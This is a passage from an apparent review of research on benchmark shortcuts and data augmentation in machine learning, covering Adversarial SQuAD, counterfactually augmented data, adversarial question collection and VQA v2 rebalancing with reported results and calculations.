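| Neither score changes much | The model can't handle the change | Spelling errors, length mismatch |
| The original score falls | The changed data conflict with the original data, or one of the two has artefacts that the other lacks | Numerical reasoning, Adversarial SQuAD |

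All but the last of these tests come from MultiNLI, a dataset similar to SNLI, in which a model judges whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The word-overlap test adds "and true is true" to the second sentence. After training on 100 such examples, ESIM, a model from 2017, closed more than 90% of the gap, and its score on the original test set stayed high. It had failed because its training data had contained nothing like them. But the added phrase is always the same, so the model may only have learned to ignore it. The result doesn't show that the model relies less on word overlap in general.

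Fine-tuning barely helped with spelling errors, such as "ordets" for "orders". A version of ESIM that also processed words letter by letter did no better, so Liu and colleagues conclude that the weakness goes beyond how the model represents words.

On numerical reasoning, 100 examples closed the whole gap for ESIM, but its original score fell substantially. A model is unlikely to learn arithmetic from 100 examples, and Liu and colleagues found that it didn't need to. Three rules about the phrases "more than" and "less than" are enough to label 82% of the 7,596 items correctly:

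1. If neither sentence contains one of the phrases, answer "contradicts". This is right for all 1,235 such items.
2. If the second sentence contains one, answer "neither". This is right for 2,532 of 2,664 items.
3. If only the first sentence contains one, answer "follows". This is right for 2,466 of 3,697 items.

The changed test had its own artefacts, and a model that learned them would do worse on the original data, where those patterns don't hold.

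Inoculation is uninformative when most changed examples have the same label, because a model can close the gap by always giving that label. The transformed HotpotQA would have this problem if Trivedi and colleagues had not balanced its labels for training.

### Adversarial SQuAD

The best-known case of a model learning the wrong thing from adversarial examples involves SQuAD, a benchmark of questions about single paragraphs. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) added a false sentence to the end of each paragraph. One question asks which ABC division handles domestic television distribution. Their procedure, AddSent, works on this question as follows.

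1. Change words in the question so that the new sentence can't answer the real one. "ABC" becomes "NBC", and "domestic" becomes "foreign".
2. Pick a false answer of the right type from a fixed list, which has one answer for each of 26 types. Here it is "Central Park".
3. Combine the two into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Have crowd workers correct the grammar and discard any sentence that contradicts the true answer.

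AddSent can produce up to five sentences per question, and it scores the model on the one that leads to its worst answer. Across 16 models, the average F1 score fell from 75.4 to 36.4.

Jia and Liang then used the first three steps to make a false sentence for each training example, and trained the BiDAF model on the original examples and the versions with false sentences added. They also made a second test, AddSentMod, which puts the false sentence at the start of the paragraph and uses a different list of false answers. All scores are F1.

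| Test set | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Original SQuAD | 75.8 | 75.1 |
| AddSent | 34.8 | 70.4 |
| AddSentMod | 34.3 | 39.2 |

In the first two rows, the training recovered 87% of the loss and lowered the score on the original test set by 0.7 points. But the model did almost as badly on AddSentMod as before. Jia and Liang infer that the model had learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject the usual false answers.

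The original test set can't show whether a model has learned to read more carefully or just matches words everywhere except in the last sentence. Its paragraphs have no false sentences, so matching words with the question usually leads to the right answer, and both kinds of model can score about the same.

A fall in the original score is ambiguous too. Suppose a model answers 75 of 100 original questions correctly, 15 of them only by word matching. If training removes this shortcut and teaches the model nothing else, its score falls to 60. A loss can also come from the way the model was trained. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned BiDAF on 400 adversarial examples, which closed more than 60% of the gap but lowered its score on original SQuAD by 7%, about ten times the loss that Jia and Liang found. Part of the difference is probably because Jia and Liang also trained on the original examples, while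 Liu and colleagues fine-tuned only on changed ones.

### Varying the false sentences

In 2018, Wang and Bansal removed both clues from the training data. They put the false sentence at a random position and drew each false answer at random from real SQuAD answers of the same type. The table gives F1 scores for a model stronger than BiDAF.

| Training | Original SQuAD | AddSent | AddSentMod |
|---|---|---|---|
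| Ordinary | 84.65 | 42.45 | 41.96 |
| False sentence always last, fixed list of answers | 83.76 | 79.55 | 46.85 |
| Random position, varied answers | 83.49 | 76.95 | 77.06 |

The two kinds of adversarial training differ by only 0.27 points on the original test set but by 30 points on AddSentMod. Most of the improvement came from using random positions, with which the model scored 73.65 on AddSentMod even with the fixed list of answers.

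The remaining loss on original SQuAD nearly disappeared when Wang and Bansal gave the model extra inputs that marked synonyms and antonyms across the question and the paragraph. With these inputs, the model scored 84.49 on the original test after adversarial training and 84.62 after ordinary training.

Chen and Tanrikulu (2024), in *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation*, repeated the inoculation experiment with a small version of ELECTRA, a language model from 2020. They compared randomly chosen inoculation examples with the 500 on which the model's answers had varied most in quality over several rounds of training. To check for the position clue, they also tested the model on Adversarial SQuAD with each paragraph's sentences shuffled. Scores are again F1.

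| Inoculation | Original SQuAD | Adversarial SQuAD | Adversarial SQuAD, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3 | 71.0 | 69.1 |
| 700 random examples | 84.2 | 81.3 | 73.9 |
| 500 selected examples | 83.6 | 83.4 | 76.0 |

With random examples, the model gained 10.3 points on the ordinary adversarial test but only 4.9 on the shuffled one. Chen and Tanrikulu suggest that selecting examples counteracts this overfitting, because the shuffled score rose further. But shuffling cost the model about 7.4 points after either kind of inoculation, compared with 2.0 before. By that measure, selected examples taught the position clue just as strongly, and their advantage came from something else. (Chen and Tanrikulu don't mention keeping the inoculation examples out of the test sets, so the gains may be overstated.)

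*Diversify Your Datasets* (2019) extends inoculation to make this kind of check systematic. It describes how to generate training and test items from templates so that they differ along one chosen dimension at a time, which lets researchers see whether a model has learned a type of inference or only the pattern in which it appeared during training.

### Controls on the sufficiency transformation

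XLNet's EM scores fell by about 18 points on the transformed HotpotQA, and Trivedi and colleagues had to show that the drop came from removing the shortcut. They considered two other explanations: the grouped metric might lower scores by itself, and the sufficiency test might contain wrong labels.

Scoring three near-copies of each question together barely lowered XLNet's scores, so grouping doesn't always make a test much harder. But a model that gets one near-copy right will usually get the others right too. A model that is right 60% of the time gets all three copies right 60% of the time if it makes the same mistakes on each, but only about 22% of the time (0.6³) if its mistakes are independent. The three sufficiency contexts differ more than the copies do, so mistakes on them are probably less closely linked, and grouping them may lower scores more.

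The transformation produces a wrong label when it removes a supporting paragraph but a distractor supplies the needed information. Crowd workers found this problem in 2 of 115 questions. One asks whether Greg Costikyan, a game designer, has the same profession as the drummer John Dolmayan. A distractor about Dolmayan's band, System of a Down, also gives his role.

Trivedi and colleagues then estimated how many points such substitutes would cost a person who makes no other mistakes. Each question has eight distractors. If each has a 1.7% chance of being a substitute, independently of the others, the probability of k substitutes is

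P(k) = C(8, k) × 0.017ᵏ × 0.983⁸⁻ᵏ

where C(8, k) is the number of ways to choose k distractors out of eight.

On the original task, a person earns a point by naming the annotated supporting paragraphs. With k substitutes there are k + 1 interchangeable paragraphs, so the chance of naming the annotated one is 1/(k + 1). On the transformed task, the person earns nothing, because a context labelled "insufficient" is sufficient, so a correct judgement counts as wrong. The expected loss is therefore the sum of P(k)/(k + 1) for k from 1 to 8.

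| Substitutes (k) | Probability P(k) | Expected loss P(k)/(k + 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1206 | 0.0603 |
| 2 | 0.0073 | 0.0024 |
| 3 | 0.0003 | 0.0001 |
| 4 to 8 | below 0.0001 | below 0.0001 |
| Total | | 0.0628 |

The estimated loss from wrong labels is 6.28 points, about a third of XLNet's 18-point fall. Trivedi and colleagues conclude that wrong labels can't explain most of the fall.

That conclusion depends heavily on the two substitutes. With 2 cases in 115, the true rate could plausibly be from 0.2% to 6%. The same formula gives a loss of 1 to 18 points for that range, and at the upper end wrong labels could account for the whole fall. The estimate also depends on which score is used. If a person only has to answer the question, substitutes don't lower the score on the original task, and the expected loss on the transformed task is the full 13% of questions that have at least one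 substitute.

### How a near-perfect score can hide a response to editing

A model can also do well on a rewritten benchmark by detecting how the researchers made the items. In ChainCheck (November 2026), Han and colleagues measure this by comparing the original passages with a version whose link is broken and a control whose link survives the edit. For the question about Kasper Schmeichel's father, the versions would look like this:

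| | No edit | Edited text |
|---|---|---|
| Link holds | Both paragraphs name Peter | Both paragraphs name someone else |
| Link broken | Not possible | Kasper's paragraph names Peter, but the 1992 vote paragraph names someone else |

The ordinary score is the share of pairs in which a system ranks the original above the version with the broken link. Chance is 0.5. ChainCheck adds two measures:

- **Chain effect:** the share of pairs in which the system ranks the control above the broken version, minus 0.5.
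- **Edit effect:** the share in which it ranks the original above the control, minus 0.5.

A system that only follows the link would have a chain effect of 0.5 and an edit effect of zero. The table shows three of the eight systems that Han and colleagues tested on 324 pairs from *MuSiQue*, all built on the language model Qwen3.8-27B.

| System | Ordinary score | Chain effect | Edit effect |
|---|---|---|---|
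| Simple classifier reading one layer of the model | 0.968 | −0.025 | +0.438 |
| Model fine-tuned to judge sufficiency | 0.994 | +0.395 | +0.438 |
| Model without extra training | 0.889 | +0.312 | +0.102 |

The simple classifier has a near-perfect ordinary score but does not measurably respond to the broken link when both versions contain an edit. The model without extra training has the lowest ordinary score of the eight systems, but it is the only one that responds more to the broken link than to the edit.

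Han and colleagues chose this comparison after seeing the results, so they wrote down three predictions before testing further. They expected the trained systems to respond more to the edit than to the link, and the untrained model to do the opposite. They also expected the untrained model's edit effect to be larger when the new name was real than when it was invented. It was, but they don't count this as confirmation because their statistical test ignored overlaps between the two sets of pairs. The first two predictions held on another 122 pairs from MuSiQue, but neither held on 2,276 independent pairs from HotpotQA. On HotpotQA, one of the six trained systems covered by the prediction responded about equally to the edit and the link, and so did the untrained model. The ranking of systems therefore doesn't carry over across datasets, but the trained systems' response to editing does.

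The control was also flawed because it has edits in two passages, while the broken version has an edit in only one. A system that penalises edits would therefore favour the broken version. Han and colleagues corrected this by making a broken version with a different new name in each passage. On the 122 MuSiQue pairs, the simple classifier's chain effect then rose from −0.205 to +0.180, so the earlier negative figure came at least partly from how the researchers built the comparison.

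A program checked that each edit left the passage's word overlap with the question unchanged, and it rejected 125 of 463 candidates from MuSiQue because the control failed this check. No person checked whether the edited passages read naturally. Outside researchers can repeat the MuSiQue tests of untrained models, but the HotpotQA pairs and the trained systems are not public.

### What this implies for tests that delete evidence

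Deleting a paragraph removes words that match the question, so Han and colleagues' surface classifier could detect most deletions, even though they add no unexpected names to the text. When the team removed all the supporting paragraphs, the classifier ranked the complete context higher in about 96% of pairs. For continuous texts, Trivedi and colleagues had suggested carefully replacing facts instead of deleting them, but the ChainCheck results show that replacement also leaves traces.

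In a deletion test, the equivalent of ChainCheck's control is to delete a paragraph that isn't needed. The HotpotQA transformation does this by removing a random distractor from the complete context. The complete context and each insufficient one then share eight of their nine paragraphs. The ninth is a supporting paragraph in the complete context and a distractor in the insufficient one.

Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, measured the traces of this kind of swap on HotpotQA. They calculated the share of the question's words that each passage contains, giving rare words more weight, and took the lowest share in each set. This number alone identified the sufficient set in 94% of pairs, because a distractor usually matches the question less well than the paragraph it replaces. When they added the same five passages to both sets, the figure fell to 54%, and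 with 20 it fell to 51%, because the added passages often had the lowest share in both sets and so the two sets tied.

The shared paragraphs in the transformed HotpotQA probably hide this clue in the same way, but they may not hide others. A classifier that read only the passages, not the question, still picked the sufficient set in 76% of pairs with five added passages and 74% with 20. Supporting paragraphs evidently differ from distractors in ways unrelated to the particular question. A model that used these differences would be judging paragraphs separately, so the DiRe probe should count this as disconnected reasoning. This may be one reason XLNet still scored 40.7 on the probe of the transformed dataset.

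Matching the number of passages also matters. In the IIRC dataset, sufficient and insufficient sets differ in size, and Chen and colleagues could identify the sufficient set 89% of the time just by counting passages.

### Checks for each method

After adversarial training, a model needs at least two tests besides the original one. One should contain adversarial examples built differently from those in training, as AddSentMod does. The other should be a separate benchmark, to check whether the training made the model worse on other data. In Chen and Tanrikulu's experiment, inoculation with 700 random examples lowered the model's TriviaQA score from 49.8 to 48.0 F1.

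A rewritten benchmark needs a control in which researchers make a similar change that doesn't alter the correct answer. The same kind of control works for pictures. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) uses an AI image editor to remove objects from pictures. As a control, the same editor redrew 500 pictures without removing anything. The model's answers shifted much less than when an object was removed, so redrawing alone can't explain the larger shift.

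People should also check the new labels. Qiu and colleagues had two annotators review 250 fact-checking items whose evidence was supposed to be related to the claim but inconclusive. The annotators rejected 10.8%, including some in which the evidence settled the claim. The researchers also recommend reporting how each item with insufficient evidence was made, because a model that recognises one kind may fail on another.

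Finally, people should take the changed test. Jia and Liang gave SQuAD items to crowd workers, who scored 92.6 F1 on the originals and 79.5 on AddSent. Most of this drop comes from AddSent's scoring, which counts the worst result over as many as five versions of a question, so one careless mistake is enough to lower the score. When workers saw a single randomly chosen false sentence, they scored 89.2. The false sentences seem to have confused people too, but they caused only 27% of the new errors people made on AddSent, compared with 97% for the models.

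The grouped metric on the transformed HotpotQA would penalise careless mistakes in a similar way. A person who judges each context correctly 95% of the time, with independent mistakes, would get all three labels right on 86% of questions. The estimated human loss of 6.28 points leaves out such mistakes, and Trivedi and colleagues did not have people take the transformed test. Scoring people under the same rule would show how much of XLNet's 18-point fall comes from the difficulty of the test.

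## When does adding examples to the training data help in other tasks?

Outside multi-hop question answering, adding examples to the training data reliably helps on test items that resemble the added examples. Gains on other data are less certain and depend mostly on how varied the added examples are and how much ordinary data the model already has.

A program writes AddDoc's false paragraphs, but in other tasks researchers have often asked people to write the new examples, in one of two ways. Counterfactually augmented data combines existing examples with copies that people have edited just enough to change the correct label. In adversarial data collection, people try to write new examples that a model gets wrong, and the model answers them in real time.

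### Edits that flip the correct label

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, collected counterfactual examples for IMDb film reviews, which a classifier must label positive or negative. Crowd workers edited each review so that the opposite label applied. They had to keep the review coherent and make no unnecessary changes. In one review, the worker changed "worst" to "wildest" and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8.

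The rule against unnecessary changes removes the shortcut. In the original reviews, "horror" was more common in negative reviews and "romantic" in positive ones, and simple classifiers gave both words a lot of weight. But the workers could reverse a review's sentiment without changing the film's genre, so they had no reason to remove "horror". After the editing, each horror review appears once as negative and once as positive, so the word no longer predicts the label.

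The table compares the accuracy, in percent, of models trained on 3,400 original reviews with that of models trained on 1,700 originals and their 1,700 edited copies.

| Test set | Recurrent network, originals only | Recurrent network, with edited copies | BERT, originals only | BERT, with edited copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original IMDb | 80.4 | 81.5 | 90.2 | 88.5 |
| Edited IMDb | 59.6 | 92.0 | 86.1 | 95.1 |
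| Amazon reviews | 65.9 | 82.7 | 80.0 | 85.1 |
| Twitter posts | 55.3 | 68.7 | 79.3 | 82.9 |
| Yelp reviews | 78.0 | 86.2 | 85.3 | 89.4 |

The gains on the edited reviews are weak evidence, because the same procedure produced the training and test items. The last three rows are more convincing because they use outside test sets. Adding the edited copies helped in 14 of the 15 comparisons there, which cover five models, though BERT gained much less than the recurrent network.

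For SNLI, workers edited either the first or the second sentence of each pair to fit each of the other two labels, so every original pair became five. Three of the five have the same second sentence with three different labels, which makes that sentence useless on its own. A partial-input baseline that saw only the second sentence got 60.2% of the original test items right after training on 8,300 original pairs, and 44.0% after training on the same number of mixed pairs. (Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton emphasise a larger fall, from 69%, but that model had 500,000 training pairs.)

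BERT took both sentences as input. Training it on the mixed data raised its accuracy on pairs with an edited first sentence from 44.6% to 64.6%, but lowered its accuracy on the original test set from 77.8% to 73.5%.

Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining the Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, use a small regression model to explain why a model would rely on genre. Suppose the label depends only on sentiment, and sentiment and genre have a common cause. A model that measures sentiment perfectly gives genre no weight, but if its measurement is noisy, genre helps it estimate the sentiment. With every coefficient and variance in their equations set to 1, adding noise lowers the weight on sentiment from 1 to 0.6 and raises the weight on genre from 0 to 0.2. An editor who changes the sentiment but not the genre breaks the link between them, so the weight on genre returns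 to 0 even with noise.

They also compared the crowd workers' edits with those of programs that rewrite positive reviews as negative ones and vice versa. BERT scored 1.9 to 9.5 points higher on Yelp reviews when it trained on the human edits. Those programs date from 2020 or earlier, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well current language models could edit reviews.

### Valid features that the edits miss

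Other researchers have had less success with the same kind of data. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, cite a 2020 experiment in which models trained on counterfactual SNLI data did no better on other datasets than models trained on ordinary SNLI data. They argue that counterfactual examples teach a model to use the features that workers edited and to ignore all others, including valid ones.

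In the first sentence of one of their examples, a woman stands next to her two children, who are eating a pizza. In the second, the two children are eating something, which follows from the first. A worker can make the second sentence contradict the first by changing "eating" to "drinking" or "two" to "three". If every worker changes the verb, the number appears equally often with both labels. The number then looks as irrelevant as "horror" did in the film reviews, and the model learns to ignore it.

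Joshi and He make the argument precise with a linear model. The label is +1 or −1. In the training data, real and spurious features depend on the label equally strongly and have the same amount of random noise. In the test data, the spurious features are unrelated to the label. The target model uses all the real features and none of the spurious ones, and a model's error is the average squared difference between its output and the target's.

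The target model multiplies each real feature by half its average value for the label +1, and each spurious feature by zero. With no counterfactual examples, the learned model uses a third for both. Its error is

2 × (1/2 − 1/3)² + (1/3)² = 1/6, or about 0.17.

The first term comes from giving the real features too little weight, and the second from giving the spurious ones any weight.

Suppose the workers edit a share m of the real signal. The model learns to ignore the spurious features, but it also ignores the real features that no one edited. The error is then (1 − m) / (2(1 + m)).

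| Training data | Error |
|---|---|
| No counterfactual examples | 0.17 |
| Edits cover 25% of the real signal | 0.30 |
| Edits cover 50% | 0.17 |
| Edits cover 75% | 0.07 |
| Edits cover 100% | 0 |

In this model, counterfactual examples do harm if they cover less than half of the real signal. Joshi and He put the threshold at about 77%, but their proof leaves out a term by treating the edited and unedited features as unrelated in the test data, although both follow the label. The correction doesn't affect their main point, that editing only a small part of the real signal can be worse than editing nothing.

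They found the same pattern in real data. They sorted the SNLI edits by type, such as inserting words or replacing a single word, and trained RoBERTa on 700 original examples and 700 edits of one type. After training on insertions, the model got 79.3% right on a test of insertions but only 55.0% on a test of negations. A model trained on 1,400 ordinary examples got 74.9% and 69.3% on the same tests. Training on replacements of whole phrases, a broader type of edit, carried over better to other types.

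The harm largely disappeared when the edits made up only 10% of a training set of 7,000 examples. The model trained with insertions scored 77.3% on negations, the same as the model trained with ordinary data, but its advantage on insertions also shrank to less than a percentage point.

The variety of edits matters more than the number of examples. With the training set fixed at 1,400 examples, adding more types of edit improved accuracy on MultiNLI, a dataset the model had not trained on. Adding more counterfactual data with the usual mix of edits had diminishing returns, and beyond about 2,000 examples the same amount of ordinary data worked better. The benefit also depended on the model. BERT did about equally well on MultiNLI with counterfactual and ordinary data (60.2% and 59.7%), while the stronger RoBERTa did worse with counterfactual data (70.0% against 73.8%). A stronger model may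 gain less from the edits because it has already learned the same things in its earlier training, but two models are weak evidence for this.

Counterfactual edits can also add artefacts. The link between negation and contradiction in SNLI was even stronger in the edited data. On MultiNLI items that contain a negation but aren't contradictions, models trained on the edited data got 55.7% right, compared with 63.3% for models trained on ordinary data.

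One remedy is to allow larger edits. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) had a language model rewrite film reviews, keeping only a loose similarity to the originals. In some settings, training on these rewrites worked better than training on minimal edits made by people.

### Questions written to fool a model

In adversarial data collection, writers create examples from scratch, using the model's mistakes as a guide. In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) tested whether this produces better training data than ordinary question writing. They randomly assigned crowd workers to try to fool BERT, try to fool ELECTRA, or write questions with no model involved. All three groups worked from the same pool of 10,000 short Wikipedia passages and wrote five questions per passage. Workers earned 75 cents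 per passage, and those trying to fool a model earned another 15 cents for each question it answered wrongly.

The researchers then built three training sets of about 11,300 questions each, with the same number of questions on each passage. If two of the five questions on a passage had fooled BERT, those two went into the first set. The second set included any two questions on that passage from the group trying to fool BERT, and the third included two from the group without a model.

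They trained models on each set alone and on each set combined with 23,100 existing questions from Natural Questions, a dataset of real search queries. The table shows the combined results as average EM over two collections of tests. The first is three adversarial test sets from an earlier project. The second is 12 varied datasets, including HotpotQA, SQuAD and a set of biomedical questions. (One of the 12 is Natural Questions itself.)

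| Training data | BERT, 3 adversarial sets | BERT, 12 varied sets | RoBERTa, 3 adversarial sets | RoBERTa, 12 varied sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing questions only | 8.9 | 20.2 | 26.7 | 46.6 |
| Plus questions that fooled BERT | 22.7 | 29.3 | 36.9 | 42.2 |
| Plus any questions from workers trying to fool BERT | 23.8 | 33.6 | 37.0 | 47.0 |
| Plus ordinary questions | 19.1 | 35.4 | 28.7 | 47.7 |

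On the adversarial sets, both models gained most from adversarial questions. On the varied sets, both gained most from ordinary ones. BERT improved whatever the researchers added, so a comparison with the existing questions alone would have made the adversarial questions look like a success. The third group shows that ordinary questions would have done more for the same number of examples. For RoBERTa, adding the questions that had fooled BERT lowered the average on the varied sets by more than 4 points. (The published ELECTRA scores for that training mix are identical to BERT's on 10 of the 12 sets, which looks like a copying error, so the table omits ELECTRA.)

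BERT scored higher on all 12 varied datasets after training on the new set of ordinary questions alone than after training on the new set of questions that had fooled it. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues report that the difference was statistically significant on 9 of them. For other models, DROP was an exception. It contains many questions about numbers and was itself collected adversarially. RoBERTa scored 34.1 on DROP after training on the questions that had fooled BERT, and 24.4 after training on ordinary ones.

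The exception suggests why the adversarial questions worked badly as training data elsewhere. Workers paid for fooling a model ask fewer of the kinds of questions it answers well. In development sets of 1,130 questions each, only 50 of the questions that had fooled BERT began with "when", compared with 148 of the ordinary ones. Questions that required reasoning about numbers were more common, at 11 in a sample of 100, against 7 for ordinary questions. The bonus changed the mix of questions as well as their difficulty, and most other datasets have a mix closer to that of the ordinary questions.

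Models also did better on the varied sets when they were trained on all the questions workers wrote to fool BERT, rather than only the ones that succeeded. The successful questions may include more odd or faulty ones, since a model will often "fail" on a question whose reference answer is wrong. Other workers checked only about a fifth of the questions.

This experiment measured accuracy on other data, not how much a model relied on a particular shortcut. A model could rely on shortcuts less and still score lower on the varied sets because it was trained on too few questions about dates.

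### Augmentation compared with other remedies

In *Generalized but not Robust?*, Gokhale, Mishra and colleagues (2022) compared data augmentation with three alternatives: adding whole datasets for the same task; filtering, which removed the 90% of training examples that looked easiest to solve by a shortcut; and debiasing, which changes the training method so that the model learns less from known biases. They trained RoBERTa on SNLI and BERT on Natural Questions, and tested each model on its own dataset, on other datasets, and on items with small changes such as swapped letters or synonyms. The scores are accuracy for SNLI and exact match (EM) for question answering.

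| Training | SNLI: own test | SNLI: other datasets | SNLI: small changes | Questions: own test | Questions: other datasets | Questions: small changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.6 | 61.7 | 79.7 | 63.8 | 32.9 | 59.5 |
| More datasets | 87.8 | 63.3 | 80.0 | 65.1 | 42.7 | 61.0 |
| Augmentation | 87.2 | 63.1 | 80.0 | 63.8 | 32.4 | 60.5 |
| Debiasing | 81.8 | 63.4 | 80.1 | 64.6 | 34.3 | 60.6 |
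| Filtering | 62.6 | 65.8 | 64.3 | 49.6 | 21.4 | 47.4 |

Gokhale and colleagues augmented the training data with generic word edits, which made little difference to either task. These edits don't target any shortcut, so the result doesn't test adversarial augmentation. In question answering, the edits slightly lowered the score on other datasets, while adding real datasets raised it by almost 10 points.

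The average for small changes also obscures differences between them. On SNLI, augmentation raised accuracy by 2 to 4 points on three of the six kinds of change, including the word edits used in training, but lowered it by 3.6 points on swapped letters. So even generic augmentation helped mainly against changes like those in the training data.

Gokhale and colleagues used adversarial augmentation in a third task, recognising handwritten digits. A program altered the training images in whatever way most increased the model's error. This raised accuracy on other digit datasets from 46.0% to 53.2% and made the model more resistant to attacks than any other method they tried. But their debiasing method reached 68.7% on the other datasets. It randomly changed textures and colours and trained the model to give the same answer for each version of an image. Although they class it as debiasing, it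 also trains the model on altered copies, and it alters features that differ between the datasets.

### When blocking one shortcut strengthens another

A model that loses one shortcut may rely more on another, as Guo and colleagues found with BERT on HotpotQA. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) studied this in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, using pictures in which they controlled two shortcuts, the background and an object beside a car. The model must decide whether the car in each picture of their UrbanCars dataset is an urban type, such as a sedan, or a country type, such as a truck. In the training pictures, the background and the object each match the type of car 95% of the time.

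After ordinary training, an image classifier scored 97.6% on pictures with the same mix as the training data. Its accuracy fell by 15.3 points when only the background didn't match, 11.2 when only the object didn't match, and 69.2 when neither matched. Testing one shortcut at a time would have badly underestimated the problem, because the other shortcut usually still led to the right answer.

The table shows how far accuracy fell with three kinds of augmentation. CutMix, a common way to improve image classifiers in general, pastes a patch of one training picture into another. The targeted method alters the parts of a picture that carry a shortcut. The combined method, which Li and colleagues designed, swaps backgrounds and objects between the two types of car and trains a separate final layer of the network for each kind of change.

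| Training | Background doesn't match | Object doesn't match | Neither matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| CutMix | 45.0 | 4.8 | 86.5 |
| Targeted method | 16.0 | none | 19.4 |
| Combined method | 2.1 | 2.7 | 5.9 |

CutMix more than halved the effect of the object but almost tripled the effect of the background. Li and colleagues say that the targeted method also strengthened the background shortcut, but the increase was only 0.7 points, and the model did far better than before when neither cue matched.

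The evidence from ordinary photographs is weaker. In ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, many training pictures of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters, and models learn to associate watermarks with cartons. Adding a watermark to the test pictures raised accuracy on cartons by 30 points after ordinary training and by 36 points after training on pictures with altered textures. Li and colleagues interpret the larger rise as a stronger watermark shortcut. But ImageNet has only 50 validation pictures per category, so the 6-point difference comes from three pictures.

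Covering all the known shortcuts at once worked better. Li and colleagues trained one classifier on altered textures, backgrounds and watermarks together, and all five of their measures of shortcut use on ImageNet improved over ordinary training, although one barely changed. Using a separate final layer for each type of alteration improved four of the five further. This approach requires knowing all the shortcuts in advance.

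### Edits that change the shortcut and keep the label

If researchers know the shortcut, they can edit the shortcut instead of the label. *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization* (Feder, Wald and colleagues, 2023) did this with medical notes. Hospitals often send patients with certain conditions to certain caregivers, so a model can learn to predict a diagnosis from a caregiver's writing style. Feder and colleagues had a language model rewrite each note in the style of other caregivers and kept the diagnosis the same. This improved accuracy on data where the link between caregiver and diagnosis was different.

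An edit that flips the label makes every feature it leaves unchanged look irrelevant to the label. It can therefore stop a model from relying on shortcuts that no one has noticed, but also on valid features, as in Joshi and He's model. An edit that changes only the shortcut, by contrast, leaves the valid features as useful as before, but also every other shortcut. It can also introduce errors. For example, if one caregiver always records blood pressure, a careless rewrite in that caregiver's style might invent a reading. Feder and colleagues reduce this risk by giving the language model that does the rewriting other data about the patient.

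In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) measured how a known shortcut affects six open language models from the Gemma, Mistral and Qwen families in each of two tasks. In the first, the model judges whether a solution to a maths problem is correct, and the shortcut is a sentence at the end giving the user's opinion. In the second, the model decides whether a biography describes an attorney or a paralegal, and the shortcut is the person's gender.

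Matton and colleagues fine-tuned the models on skewed data, in which one value of the shortcut went with one label 95% of the time, and then tested them with the link reversed. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same models on balanced data, in which the shortcut was equally common with both labels. They didn't add examples to the skewed data, but ideal counterfactual examples would create the same balance. The scores below are the chance that a model ranks a random item from one class above a random item from the other, so guessing gives 0.5. They are averages for models trained only on the labels.

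| Models | Maths solutions | Occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on skewed data | 0.077 | 0.378 |
| Fine-tuned on balanced data | 0.791 | 0.945 |
| Fine-tuned on skewed data, with averaging at test time | 0.676 | 0.945 |

A score of 0.077 means the models almost always followed the user's opinion instead of the maths. Balanced training data largely fixed this, so current models of this size still benefit from training data in which a shortcut fails.

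The method in the last row needs no new training. For each test item, Matton and colleagues create a version for each value of the shortcut and average the model's predictions. In their mathematical model, a skew of 95% to 5% multiplies or divides the odds by 19, depending on the shortcut's value. Suppose the content of a biography makes "attorney" four times as likely as "paralegal", a probability of 80%. With the gender that favours "paralegal", the model's odds of "attorney" fall to 4/19, or a probability of 17%. With the other gender, they rise to 76, or 99%. The average probability is 58%, which still favours "attorney" but is lower than the 80% the content supports. Averaging worked as well as balanced training on occupations, but not on maths solutions.

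Adversarial training of current models usually targets attacks rather than benchmark shortcuts. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) describes its usual limits: it protects against the kinds of attack in the training data and can lower performance on ordinary data. *IH-Challenge* (2026) reports a broader benefit from generating new adversarial examples throughout training. The researchers trained GPT-5-Mini to follow the right instructions when instructions from different sources conflict, and the improvement carried over to new kinds of attack and new tasks. A program could check whether each response was correct, and the researchers suspect that larger versions of this training may need such checks because the attacks could otherwise drift away from the behaviour the training is meant to improve.

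## When does rebalancing or filtering a benchmark help in other tasks?

Deleting evidence, as Trivedi and colleagues did, works only where annotators have marked which evidence each question needs. For other tasks, researchers have changed benchmarks in three other ways: pairing items so that the same cue appears with different answers, moving items between the training and test data so that relying on the cue leads to wrong answers at test time, or filtering out items that can be solved using the cue. Each method can reduce a shortcut's effect but can also leave a new artefact in the data.

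### Two pictures for every question

In the VQA (visual question answering) dataset, a model answers questions about photographs. Many answers are easy to guess from the question alone. "Tennis" is right for 41% of the questions that start with "What sport is", and answering "yes" to every question that starts with "Do you see a" gives 87% accuracy. One reason is that crowd workers could see the photograph when they wrote the question, so they asked about a clock tower, for example, only if there was one.

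In *Making the V in VQA Matter*, Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) created VQA v2 by adding similar pictures that give the same question a different answer.

1. A program finds the 24 pictures most similar to the original.
2. A worker picks one for which the question still makes sense but the original answer is wrong.
3. Ten other workers answer the question for the new picture, and their most common answer becomes the label.

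A model given only the question must give the same answer for both pictures, so it gets one wrong. Equal numbers of "yes" and "no" across the whole dataset would not have achieved this, because a model could still have learned that questions starting with "Is there a clock" had the answer "yes" 98% of the time.

The pairing is incomplete. For 22% of the questions, workers found no suitable picture among the 24, for example when they needed a banana that wasn't yellow. For about 9%, the new answer was the same as the old one.

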